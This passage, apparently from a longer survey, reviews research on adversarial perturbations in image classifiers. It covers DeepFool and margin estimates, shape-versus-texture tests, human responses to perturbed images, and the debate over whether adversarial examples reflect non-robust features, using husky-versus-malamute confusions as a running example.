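A deep network's scores are not linear in the pixels, so it has no fixed weights to put into the formula. Near a given image, however, the gradient of a score plays the same role, since it records how fast the score rises with each pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their attack on this idea. Each round of it has four steps:

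1. For every other class, compute the score gap and the difference between the two gradients.
2. Divide the gap by the ℓ2 norm of that difference to estimate the distance to the class.
3. Move the image by the smallest of these distances, straight towards the corresponding boundary.
4. Check the label, and start again from the new image if it has not changed.

The algorithm recalculates the nearest class in every round, so an image may start moving towards one breed and end up classified as another. The algorithm tends to stop exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across. For the ℓ∞ norm, they divide by the ℓ1 norm and shift every pixel value by the same amount. Fewer than three rounds were usually enough. On ImageNet, the average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's ℓ2 norm for the CaffeNet network and 0.19%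 for GoogLeNet.

In the tests by Mopuri and colleagues, DeepFool nearly always swapped the top two labels. In terms of the formula, the class with the smallest gap was usually also the nearest, as in the first photograph but not the last. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test against among DeepFool's parameters, and this setting could bias such results. If a researcher limits the search to the ten highest-scoring classes, and most of those are dogs, the search would miss a nearer truck class outside the ten. This limit could keep the new label within the top ten, but it would not explain why the label so consistently came from second place.

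An attack with a fixed budget can push an image past the nearest boundary. On the first photograph in the table, PGD lowers the dog and markings features and raises the truck feature, all by the same amount. The label is malamute with a budget of 0.4 and truck with a budget of 0.6. The distance formula therefore predicts the outcome of minimal attacks better than the outcome of attacks with larger budgets.

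### What the linear picture leaves out

In most networks the last step is linear. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of features, and the final layer weights and adds them. The cancellation of shared features therefore holds exactly at that stage. But an attacker changes pixels, so the cost also depends on how strongly each feature responds to them. If J is the matrix of those responses, the estimated distance in pixels is

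d ≈ g / ‖Jᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖₂

The effect can be large. If the markings feature in the example responds ten times as strongly to pixel changes as the other two, the dog with strong husky markings still scores 5, 3 and 0, but its distance to malamute falls from 1.00 to 0.10, while its distance to truck falls only to 0.44. The image is now close to malamute because the feature that separates the two breeds is fragile, even though the markings are strong. Non-robust features would therefore favour swaps between similar breeds if fine distinctions depended on more fragile features than coarse ones do. The formula allows for this but does not establish it.

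The estimate also treats the boundary as flat between the image and the crossing point, so curvature can make it less accurate. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites experiments in which boundaries near natural images were flat in most directions and curved in only a few, which helps to explain why DeepFool needs so few rounds. The approximation is more doubtful for distant classes, because the gradients can change more over a longer path.

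Two networks can assign the same labels but separate the breeds by different features. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) compares the gradients of a network's logit gap before and after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. It compares gradients because a boundary can rotate while nearby predictions stay the same. Rotating the boundary changes the direction perpendicular to it, so the smallest perturbation that crosses it would alter a different mixture of features.

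Decision boundaries near different photographs also have directions in common. In their work on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's label for each of many images, and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, against 10% for a random vector of the same length. Some overlap is expected, because the weight differences in a linear classifier with 1,000 classes span at most 999 dimensions, however many pixels the images have. Still, a pattern that changes a label from husky to malamute may also change the labels of many pictures without a dog, so it need not depict anything specific to either breed.

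### Measured distances

Researchers use the word "margin" for several quantities. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes three: the difference between two output scores, the distance to the boundary in pixel space, and the distance to it in a hidden layer. Only the first is easy to compute exactly in a deep network. For the other two, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the first-order estimate above, applied to the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

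Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well the score difference predicts the distance in pixels. They estimated the distance with an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation, then compared how the two measures ranked the images. On five ImageNet networks with 1,000 images each, the Kendall correlation was between 0.63 and 0.78, so, ignoring ties, the two measures put about 82% to 89% of image pairs in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, most correlations were around 0.75, but two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43.

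All these networks were trained for robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that distances may mean little in fragile models, where every image is close to a boundary, and most of the evidence on dogs comes from such models. The correlation also compares different images, so it shows whether one husky photograph is safer than another, but not whether a given photograph is closer to the malamute class or the truck class.

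Their check of the denominator is more relevant to that question. At the final layer, they could calculate the exact distance to each boundary by dividing the score difference by its own weight difference. Using this distance instead of the score difference alone raised the correlation by at most 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, so differences in the denominator mattered little in these networks.

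ImageNet may be less even, because Mopuri and colleagues found a block of highly similar weight vectors for dog breeds in GoogLeNet. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity s, the norm of the difference is proportional to √(1 − s). A similarity of 0.25, the figure for eggnog and mixing bowl, makes the denominator only 13% smaller than for unrelated classes. In the worked example, the husky and malamute have a similarity of 0.88, so the example probably exaggerates how much a small denominator protects similar breeds.

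The final layer would not favour similar classes at all under neural collapse, a state that very long training pushes networks towards. In this state, all images of a class have the same representation and the class weights are equally spaced. Every wrong class would then have the same gap and the same denominator, so malamute would be no closer than truck at that layer. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks do not quite reach this state. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) also finds that images of the same class remain substantially spread out, by amounts that differ between classes.

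Comparing an image's distances to several classes is harder than measuring its distance to the nearest one. On ImageNet, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, approximated the easiest and hardest targets by trying 100 classes drawn at random. For a husky photograph, such a draw would include malamute only about one time in ten, so the easiest target in the sample may be much harder than the easiest overall. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covered every pair of classes and found that boundary complexity varied between pairs, but the classes were the ten handwritten digits in MNIST.

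Any search for the shortest perturbation can also fail to find it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that each attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance, and that different attacks give different bounds for the same image. They therefore combined several attacks, tested them on 30 robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and kept the shortest perturbation found for each image. They gave computing time to the runs that tightened the estimate most. In the largest ℓ2 combination, 4,700 of the 12,000 network evaluations allowed per image went to runs aimed at particular high-ranking wrong classes. Under ℓ∞ the figure was only 100. This suggests that an attack without a target often misses the shortest perturbation, at least under ℓ2, and the label it returns may not be that of the nearest class.

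Upper bounds on the distances to two classes cannot prove which class is nearer. If one attack reaches malamute at 0.30 and another reaches truck at 0.75, a better search might still find a truck at 0.25. Proving that malamute is nearer would require a lower bound for truck above 0.30. If the logit gap g can change by no more than L per unit of perturbation, the distance is at least g/L. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews training methods based on this relation. Calculating the smallest valid L for a deep network is intractable in general, and a value of L that is much too large gives a bound too low to be useful. The comparison of broad and fine classes by Heidarizadeh and colleagues has the same limitation, although poor searches alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as theirs.

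Even exact distances would not be enough to identify the features that determine them. In the worked example, a husky with markings of 0.45 lies 0.45 from malamute if the classifier ignores snow. A husky with markings of 0.3 and snow of 0.4 lies at the same distance if the classifier uses snow. The two cases can be distinguished by restricting which features the attacker may change. If only the snow may change, no perturbation fools the first classifier, while a change of 1.00 fools the second. If only the markings may change, the distances are 0.45 and 0.50. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) measures such restricted distances with a version of DeepFool that moves an image only along chosen directions. In a real photograph, it is difficult to find directions that correspond to the snow or to the dog.

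## Tests of shape, colour and texture, in models and people

Shape, colour and texture are easier to manipulate separately than an object and its background, such as a dog and the snow around it, because ordinary image processing can weaken one and leave the others largely intact. Researchers mainly use two kinds of test. A cue-conflict test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and records which of the two labels the classifier returns. A suppression test removes or weakens one property and measures the loss of accuracy.

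These tests help clarify what it means for two breeds to look alike to a network. Outlines would hardly help a classifier tell a husky from a malamute. The texture of the coat and facial markings would help more, but a classifier that relies on texture may also respond to the texture of grass or snow in the background.

### Cue conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures came from 48 pictures of things like animal skin or rows of bottles. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog, cat, bear or chair.

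When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Among the networks, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The ResNet-50 architecture can also favour shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, it matched the shape 81% of the time.

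They also tested a network that can only examine patches nine pixels wide. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top five answers included the correct label 70% of the time. When the network was trained and tested on the repainted images, they did so only 10% of the time. Small local patterns therefore carry much of the information needed to label ordinary photographs. However, a top-five score is weak evidence of whether the network can tell dog breeds apart, because all five answers can be breeds of dog.

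### Problems with the shape score

Researchers have since found several faults in these images and in the test's scoring. In some images, one cue overwhelms the other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a keyboard that is unrecognisable because it is covered in elephant skin. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any label, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The usual score does not show such low rates because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

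Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows each cue separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of them distinctive in shape, such as the hourglass, and half in texture, such as brain coral. For each cue, they measure sensitivity as

(1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels for image i. A correct label in second place therefore contributes 0.5 instead of nothing. On this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, against a texture score of 0.77 on the older images. Two families of models with much larger training sets, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were more sensitive to shape than to texture.

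Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that confining the texture to the object raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images does. Part of the apparent preference for texture was therefore a response to the background.

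### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one property at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as the head. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of category names, rather than the icons that Geirhos and colleagues had used, which may have steered people towards shape.

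The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

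Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the point about training, since both use the same architecture. CLIP came closest to the human results.

Shuffling disrupts shape, but it also creates visible seams. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8 × 8 grid on unshuffled pictures. The ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54.0% with the seams alone and 6.9% with full shuffling, so the seams could account for about half of the loss.

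The operations may also do unequal amounts of damage. If shuffling destroys more of the information that separates a dog from a chair than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further under shuffling even in a classifier that uses shape and texture equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each picture with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an operation is then

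1 − J(altered) / J(original)

Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with geometric distortion at equal levels of damage, and all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blurring. They therefore conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The equal-damage comparison may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations, using a Gaussian blur instead of the edge-preserving filter and smooth warping instead of shuffling. At one representative setting, without any matching for damage, four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. Gaussian blur also weakens edges, so it removes some local shape along with the texture.

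The disagreement is therefore partly about where local shape ends and texture begins. The boundary is especially unclear for a dog's coat. For example, the edge of a husky's facial mask is both a contour and part of the fur's pattern.

### Whether the tests separate breeds

Nearly all these tests use broad categories, so any breed counts as a correct answer for a dog. If blurring made a network label every husky "malamute", the network's score would not change.

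Two experiments by Burgert and colleagues do require the exact label. One uses Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of photographs of cat and dog breeds. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 94% accuracy on it after further training. Shuffling reduced accuracy most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect, as on the researchers' other collections of everyday photographs. Networks trained from scratch on these collections depended more on texture and colour than pretrained ones did, but the one trained on the pet photographs reached only 62% accuracy on unaltered images.

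The other experiment covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after 6 × 6 shuffling. In the 16-category test, the ResNet-50 with basic training had kept 79.5% and 27.6%. Requiring exact labels nearly doubled the loss from smoothing, from about 20 to 38 percentage points, but barely changed the loss from shuffling. This suggests that fine distinctions depend more on texture than broad ones do. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 800 pictures in the broad test were ones that a ResNet-50 had already recognised with high confidence.

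Burgert and colleagues list the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the "Appenzeller" among the classes that departed most from the general pattern. The retriever depended unusually heavily on texture, and the Appenzeller depended unusually little on local shape. They describe the Appenzeller as a cheese, but the ImageNet class is a Swiss dog breed. Two exceptional breeds can't establish a pattern for the other hundred or so, especially since 88% of all classes depended more on local shape than on texture.

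Even the tests with exact labels measure only the loss of accuracy and don't record which wrong label was given. Mistaking a husky for a malamute lowers the score as much as mistaking it for a doormat. Features that two breeds share cancel out of the logit gap between them. Removing a shared feature could therefore cause dogs to be classified as something other than dogs and greatly reduce accuracy, without affecting the choice between husky and malamute. A more relevant test would measure the logit gap between those two classes before and after each operation.

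The operations also alter the background. Smoothing flattens grass as well as fur, and shuffling breaks up the landscape along with the animal. A loss of accuracy after smoothing could therefore mean that the network relied on the coat or on the grass. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013) describes an entry for the dog-breed task in the 2012 ImageNet competition that avoided this ambiguity by removing the background. The system also located parts of the dog and combined measurements of shape, colour and texture. Applying the suppression tests to dogs cut out in this way would show which properties of the animal the classifier relies on.

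### Finding features with attacks and checking them by pasting

In suppression tests, the experimenter must choose in advance which property to remove. An attack can suggest features that nobody thought to test. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) describes an attack that uses an image generator, a network that turns an internal code into a picture. The attack alters the code instead of the pixels, so it produces visible patterns and objects. The experimenter chooses a source class and a target class, then searches for generated features that make the model classify many pictures of the source class as the target class.

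A person then looks through these features for anything that resembles a natural object, and pastes a photograph of that object into new pictures of the source class. If the network then labels these pictures as the target class, it probably associates the object with that class. The test uses a photograph because a generated feature may also contain patterns that people can't interpret. An ordinary photograph was not optimised against the network, so its effect is easier to attribute to the object itself.

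In one of the cases, the source class is the Indian elephant and the target is the African elephant. The same work tried feature visualisation, which synthesises a picture of whatever most strongly activates part of a network, and found no evidence that it could suggest useful objects to paste in this case. The two elephants share many features, so the pictures synthesised for each may look much alike. The concept pictures for huskies and malamutes had the same weakness. An attack that starts from one class and targets the other is better suited to similar classes because it only has to find what separates them.

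The experiment that pasted a person into husky photographs was this kind of check, applied to two dog breeds. It found an association, but no pasting test can show how often faint perturbations exploit one.

### Perturbations shown briefly to people

Tests on people can help show whether faint perturbations contain anything recognisable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed perturbed photographs to 38 people, who chose between two classes in each session, such as cat and dog. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted further visual processing. The perturbations came from an attack on ten convolutional networks at once, each with an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre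 of gaze.

The perturbation limit was 32/255, close to the 38/255 that Ozbulak and colleagues allowed in their transfer counts. Participants could notice changes this large, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that a person with unlimited time would still identify the original animal.

A perturbation might make a picture harder to recognise simply by adding noise. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the photograph. A flipped perturbation has almost the same statistics, so it should degrade the picture about as much, but its patterns no longer line up with the image as they were designed to. In another condition, with a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40/255, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Poorer image quality alone would give them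 no reason to choose the attacker's class.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that perturbations that transfer well between networks also influence people who see the pictures only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) conclude that subtler changes influence people too. They give the example of a perturbation that makes a network mistake an elephant for a clock, but that a person might dismiss as a flaw in the image.

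### What a shift in human answers can show

People do not share a network's weights, and the perturbations were not computed from measurements of human vision. If a perturbation aimed at "dog" makes people more likely to answer "dog", and a flipped version does not, the perturbation probably contains something that people also associate with dogs. We would not expect a pattern that exploited only one network's peculiarities to move people towards that class.

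The size of the shift also matters. Suppose an attack reduces a network's accuracy from 90% to 10%, and reduces the accuracy of people who see the same pictures briefly from 75% to 70%. In log odds, the network's accuracy falls by 4.4 and people's by 0.25, about 6% as much. The two scales are not strictly comparable, since a person and a network can give different weight to the same feature. Still, a visible resemblance to the target that barely affects people is unlikely to explain nearly all of the network's errors. Most of the effect on the network would have to come from patterns that people can't see or don't use.

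Short exposures make small effects easier to detect. A person who has barely seen the animal may be close to guessing, so a little evidence can change their answer. Elsayed and colleagues limited the exposure partly for this reason.

A shift in human answers also doesn't show whether people responded to features of the object or of its surroundings. Elsayed and colleagues excluded cat and dog photographs with large green lawns or fields because almost all of them showed dogs, and participants could have used the colour as a shortcut. But the networks used in the attack were trained on ImageNet, which contains such photographs, so a perturbation towards "dog" could still have contained traces of a lawn. People might have responded to those as well as to traces of a muzzle.

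### Larger perturbations from robust models

The effect on people depends strongly on which model the attacker uses. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compares perturbations from an ordinary network with perturbations from robust networks, which are trained to resist attacks. Only the perturbations from robust networks moved people towards the intended category, and they did so from arbitrary starting pictures with an ℓ2 budget of 30. They were also more specific than blending the photograph with a picture from the target category, and some led people to recognise features of two categories in one image.

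A budget of 30 is large enough to change every pixel value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by about 20/255. The average perturbation that DeepFool needed for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's norm, which is only about 0.4 for a picture of medium brightness. The perturbations that influenced people were therefore allowed to be roughly 80 times as large as those that changed an ordinary network's answer.

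An ordinary network's perturbations did not move people towards the target class, which suggests that the breed swaps counted on such networks involve little that a person would recognise as the new breed. Elsayed and colleagues found an effect with ordinary networks, but they attacked ten at once, which favours patterns that many models share, and they showed people the altered images very briefly. The perturbations in the transfer counts may fall between these two cases, because they also fooled a second network.

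### Whether people and networks use the same features

Researchers have also asked people to guess which label a machine gave to an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably agreed with machines on several kinds of image, including handwritten digits, natural photographs and patterns like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that the agreement was weak and varied widely between participants and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and similar cues when there were few answers to choose from. Once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

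When people classify perturbed images of dogs, the test is informative only if both answer options are plausible breeds. If the options are "malamute" and "teapot", almost anyone would choose "malamute" for a perturbed husky, whatever the perturbation contained.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for differences from people that remain in robust models. They used a generator to make 1,008 images, each of which two robust classifiers labelled differently, for example as "golden retriever" and "lion". Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit. Each of the four classifiers matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to separate it from another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least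 85% of the time.

The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be near 50%, because the two models in each pair gave opposite answers and every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. None of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the others, which is more informative than the average. Results for 17 further robust models, which were not used to make the images, are easier to interpret. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore use some of the features that people use, but the features visible in their perturbations are an imperfect guide to what people would consider the defining features of a class.

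### Testing people on breeds

None of these experiments tested people on swaps between breeds. Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, of which only the golden retriever was a dog. Elsayed and colleagues merged all the breeds into one class because ordinary participants might not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever.

A breed experiment would need dog experts or trained participants, because people who can't tell a husky from a malamute in the original photographs could not show whether a perturbation had made one look like the other. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that selecting and enhancing pictures with a model helped people learn visual categories, which suggests that training is practical. The participants could then label perturbed photographs as husky or malamute, with flipped perturbations as a control. Showing some of them only the dog, cut out of the perturbed picture, would help to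 show whether any shift towards "malamute" came from the animal or the background.

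## Experiments on what the perturbation contains

People can judge whether a perturbation looks like anything, but networks may use patterns that people miss. Researchers have therefore also trained new networks on perturbations. If a network trained this way can recognise ordinary photographs, the perturbations must contain something that ordinary photographs also contain.

### The relabelling experiment

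Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, here a ResNet-50.
2. Choose a target class for every training image.
3. Perturb the image slightly, using PGD, so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
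5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Spread evenly over an image, either budget changes each pixel value by only about 2/255, so the new training set looks to a person like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random relabelling, every class was equally likely, including the true one, so a picture's visible content did not predict its label. With fixed relabelling, each picture was given the class after its true one in the list, so in CIFAR-10 all the deer were labelled "dog" and all the dogs were labelled "frog".

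| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed version, every training picture labelled "dog" showed a deer, and every picture that showed a dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned only from the visible animals would call real dogs frogs. Yet the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of unaltered test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. It must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

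A control experiment used an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Perturbations within the budget rarely change such a network's prediction, so the ones it computes should add little evidence for the target class. With fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10, the new network predicted the true label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. An arbitrary small perturbation is therefore not enough to make the new network predict the true label.

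### Predictive patterns and where they come from

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by non-robust features, which they define for two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, which means that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

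E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a faint pattern has an average of 0.3 and a perturbation can shift that average by 0.5 in either direction. An attacker can then lower it to −0.2, so the pattern is useful but not robust. Standard training still rewards a network for using the pattern because doing so improves accuracy on unmodified images.

Under this definition, the pattern can be anywhere in the picture. A perturbation covers the whole image, and one that shifts a network's prediction from "deer" towards "dog" could add traces of fur, of a lawn or of both. The new network would score well in each case, because the test photographs contain both dogs and lawns.

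Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this kind of learning does not require perturbations. He trained a network on unmodified pictures that all had wrong labels, and it still performed well on the original test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this is the same phenomenon. In their example, a moderately accurate model associates a green background with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs.

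A background cue can therefore pass from one network to another through wrong labels, just as an animal feature can. However, the frog example is hypothetical, and a perturbation of about 2/255 per pixel value is much smaller than the colour difference between a lawn and a road. If the perturbations contain traces of scenery, those traces seem more likely to be fine textures than broad areas of colour.

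The experiment also provides no direct evidence about dog breeds. CIFAR-10 has one dog class, and Restricted ImageNet merges 118 of the original classes, including the husky and the malamute, into "dog", so changing one breed into another would not change the label in either dataset.

The merger also makes the accuracies harder to interpret. The nine broad classes cover 203 original ones, and if each original class supplied the same number of test images, 58% of the images would show dogs. A network that always answered "dog" would then score 58%, not far below the 64.4% in the table. But the training set did not bias the new network towards that answer, because under fixed relabelling the pictures labelled "dog" all came from one other broad class, which can have supplied only about a tenth of the images.

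A version of the experiment that treats breeds as separate classes would be more relevant here. For instance, one could relabel perturbed images of huskies as malamutes and test the new network on images of dogs with the background removed.

### Leakage of visible features

Random relabelling has a weakness that fixed relabelling avoids. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate it with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation that can shift the feature by only 0.1 cannot reverse it, so the feature is robust. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but shifting it by 0.1 towards each target class restores a small correlation. The new network can then learn a clearly visible difference between cats and dogs from that small correlation.

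Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy under random relabelling. Such leakage may also explain part of the control result. With random relabelling, a new network trained with perturbations from the adversarially trained network still labelled 25.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly, against 10% by chance.

Leakage matters for the background explanation because snow and grass are robust features too. Under random relabelling, faint traces of them could help the new network. Under fixed relabelling, the original scenery remains in the picture and points towards the wrong label, so traces of new scenery would have to compete with it. Fixed relabelling therefore gives better evidence for patterns that small perturbations can reverse, although those patterns could still be fine background details.

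### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that the result depends on how one computes the perturbation. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, so it may add features of that class. In his example, an attack perturbs a picture of a dog towards "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack might make the picture slightly bluer.

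To prevent this, he trained ten more networks on the same data and looked for perturbations that fooled only the original one. Let f be the attacked network, fᵢ the others, y the true class and t the target. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss, which is low when a network gives the stated label with confidence. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target, while the second keeps the other ten on the true label. A pattern that all the networks associate with planes would raise the second term, so the attack avoids it.

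He then ran the usual attack and his own on CIFAR-10 and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. Transfer here means that a freshly trained network also gives the target label. The last two columns give the accuracy of the network trained on the relabelled images.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
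| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned to give the visible animals their shifted labels, so its accuracy on true labels fell below the 10% expected by chance. A perturbation can therefore change a classifier's prediction without containing any pattern that predicts the new class.

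Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing other faults would therefore not remove the vulnerability. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer as support for their view. In their own experiments, the original perturbations most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images, and Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend.

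Another part of their reply is weaker. They argue that if PGD merely leaked a little of the target class, the new network would still rely mainly on the visible animals, and they point out that theirs did not. Nakkiran's ℓ2 replication supports this, with the shifted labels scoring lower, 27.3% to 33.2%, but in his ℓ∞ replication they scored higher, 40.4% to 23.7%. The balance between visible and hidden patterns evidently depends on the attack.

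Ozbulak and colleagues kept only perturbations that also fooled a second network. Perturbations of Nakkiran's sort transfer poorly, so they probably account for few of the 84.6% of attacked canines that were misclassified as other canines. Patterns shared between networks are a more plausible explanation for those breed swaps than one network's quirks. Quirks remain a possible explanation for attacks tested only on the network that produced them, such as most DeepFool results.

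### Label noise as a source of vulnerability

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he considers free of non-robust features. Its images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a perturbation of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

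To fit a wrong label, the network has to change its prediction within a short distance of correctly labelled images. Something similar could happen if a training set contains a few huskies labelled "malamute". A network that memorises them must create small "malamute" regions among the huskies, and other husky photographs may end up close to those regions. An attack could then change the prediction from husky to malamute without adding anything typical of malamutes or the places where they live. The experiment had only two classes, so it shows that fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable, but not that attacks favour similar classes. That preference would come from annotators' mistakes, since they are more likely to confuse a husky with a malamute than with a teapot.

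### Whether other kinds of training find the same patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides supervised classification. They first made two new versions of each dataset, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. For each original image, they adjusted unrelated material until a trained network represented it in the same way as the original. They used an adversarially trained network for the robust version and an ordinary network for the non-robust version, whose images look like noise.

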